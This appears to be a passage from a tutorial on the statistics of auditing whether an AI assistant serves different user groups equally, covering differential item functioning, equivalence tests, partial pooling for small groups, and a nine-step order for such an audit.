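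In one example, Cornelis and colleagues used hospital records to predict whether patients would stay longer than three days. They divided the 13,337 patients in the test data into four groups by age and race. Adding age and race to the model seemed to help both white groups and harm both non-white groups. But for a required benefit of 0.2 percentage points, the bound exceeded 40%, so even this large dataset could not reliably show whether every group gained that much.

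### Showing that a difference is small

A test that finds no significant DIF does not establish invariance. Suppose 100 users from group A and 100 equally well-served users from group B take a probe, and 80 pass in A and 75 in B. The p-value is about 0.40, but the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −5 to 15 points, so the probe could be fair or much harder for B. *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables* (Jiang, Mai and Yuan, 2017) makes the same point about the chi-square tests for loadings and intercepts.

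An equivalence test assumes that the groups differ by more than an acceptable amount until the data show otherwise. The auditor first decides how large a difference is acceptable, then concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. In the usual test at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the accepted range. If that range is ±5 points, the probe above fails. With 1,000 users per group and pass rates of 80% and 79%, the interval would be −2 to 4 points, and the probe would pass.

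*Statistical Equivalence Testing Approaches for Mantel–Haenszel DIF Analysis* (Casabianca and Lewis, 2018) develops equivalence tests for the Mantel–Haenszel method, and *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) does so for logistic regression. Equivalence tests also need many users. If both groups truly pass 80% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,100 users per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points. Small differences can also add up. If every probe is 3 points harder for group B, each probe could pass its equivalence test while B's overall score is 3 points too low. The auditor should therefore also set a limit on the gap in overall scores.

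Partial pooling helps with small groups by combining each group's own result with what its traits would predict. Wallin and Huang describe a model that does this for item parameters. It adds up the separate effects of traits such as gender and language, then gives each combination of traits its own deviation from that sum. The model pulls the deviation more strongly towards zero for smaller groups.

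The same idea works for adherence scores. Suppose a group of 20 users scores 60%, while the separate effects of their traits predict 76%. If combinations typically deviate from these predictions by about 4 points, the pooled estimate is about 74%, because a score from 20 users can easily be 10 points off. With 2,000 users, the estimate would be about 61%. Pooling prevents many false alarms, but it can hide a severe failure in a small group. An auditor should report the group's raw score and the uncertainty of the estimate, and recruit more members of the group if the raw score is alarming.

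### The order of an audit

The order matters because errors in an early step can look like failures in a later one.

1. Decide which claim to test, which groups to compare and the smallest gap that matters. Calculate how many users this takes, and reduce the number of groups if the audit can't recruit enough.
2. Ask users which groups they belong to and what they want in the situations tested. Record other traits that might matter, such as age and length of chat history, without dividing them into brackets.
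3. Set aside some users for confirmation. All of one person's responses must stay in the same set.
4. Have users rate a sample of responses, some of them twice, and check that the groups use the rating scale alike. Compare the judge's scores with these ratings in each named group, then use FairTree to look for other groups with which the judge is too strict or erratic. Correct or replace the judge before comparing scores.
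5. Choose anchor probes using outside evidence and test the remaining probes for DIF. Use equivalence tests for any probes that the audit will describe as fair.
6. Compare service between the named groups, with and without the flagged probes. Use partial pooling for small combinations of traits.
7. Search for unnamed groups with trees, slice discovery or mixture models, using only the users not set aside.
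8. Test the few strongest findings on the users set aside, with a correction for the number of findings. If too few of them belong to a suspicious group, recruit new members.
9. Read the responses behind each confirmed gap to find its cause. Publish the number of patterns searched, the findings that failed confirmation and the groups that were too small to test.
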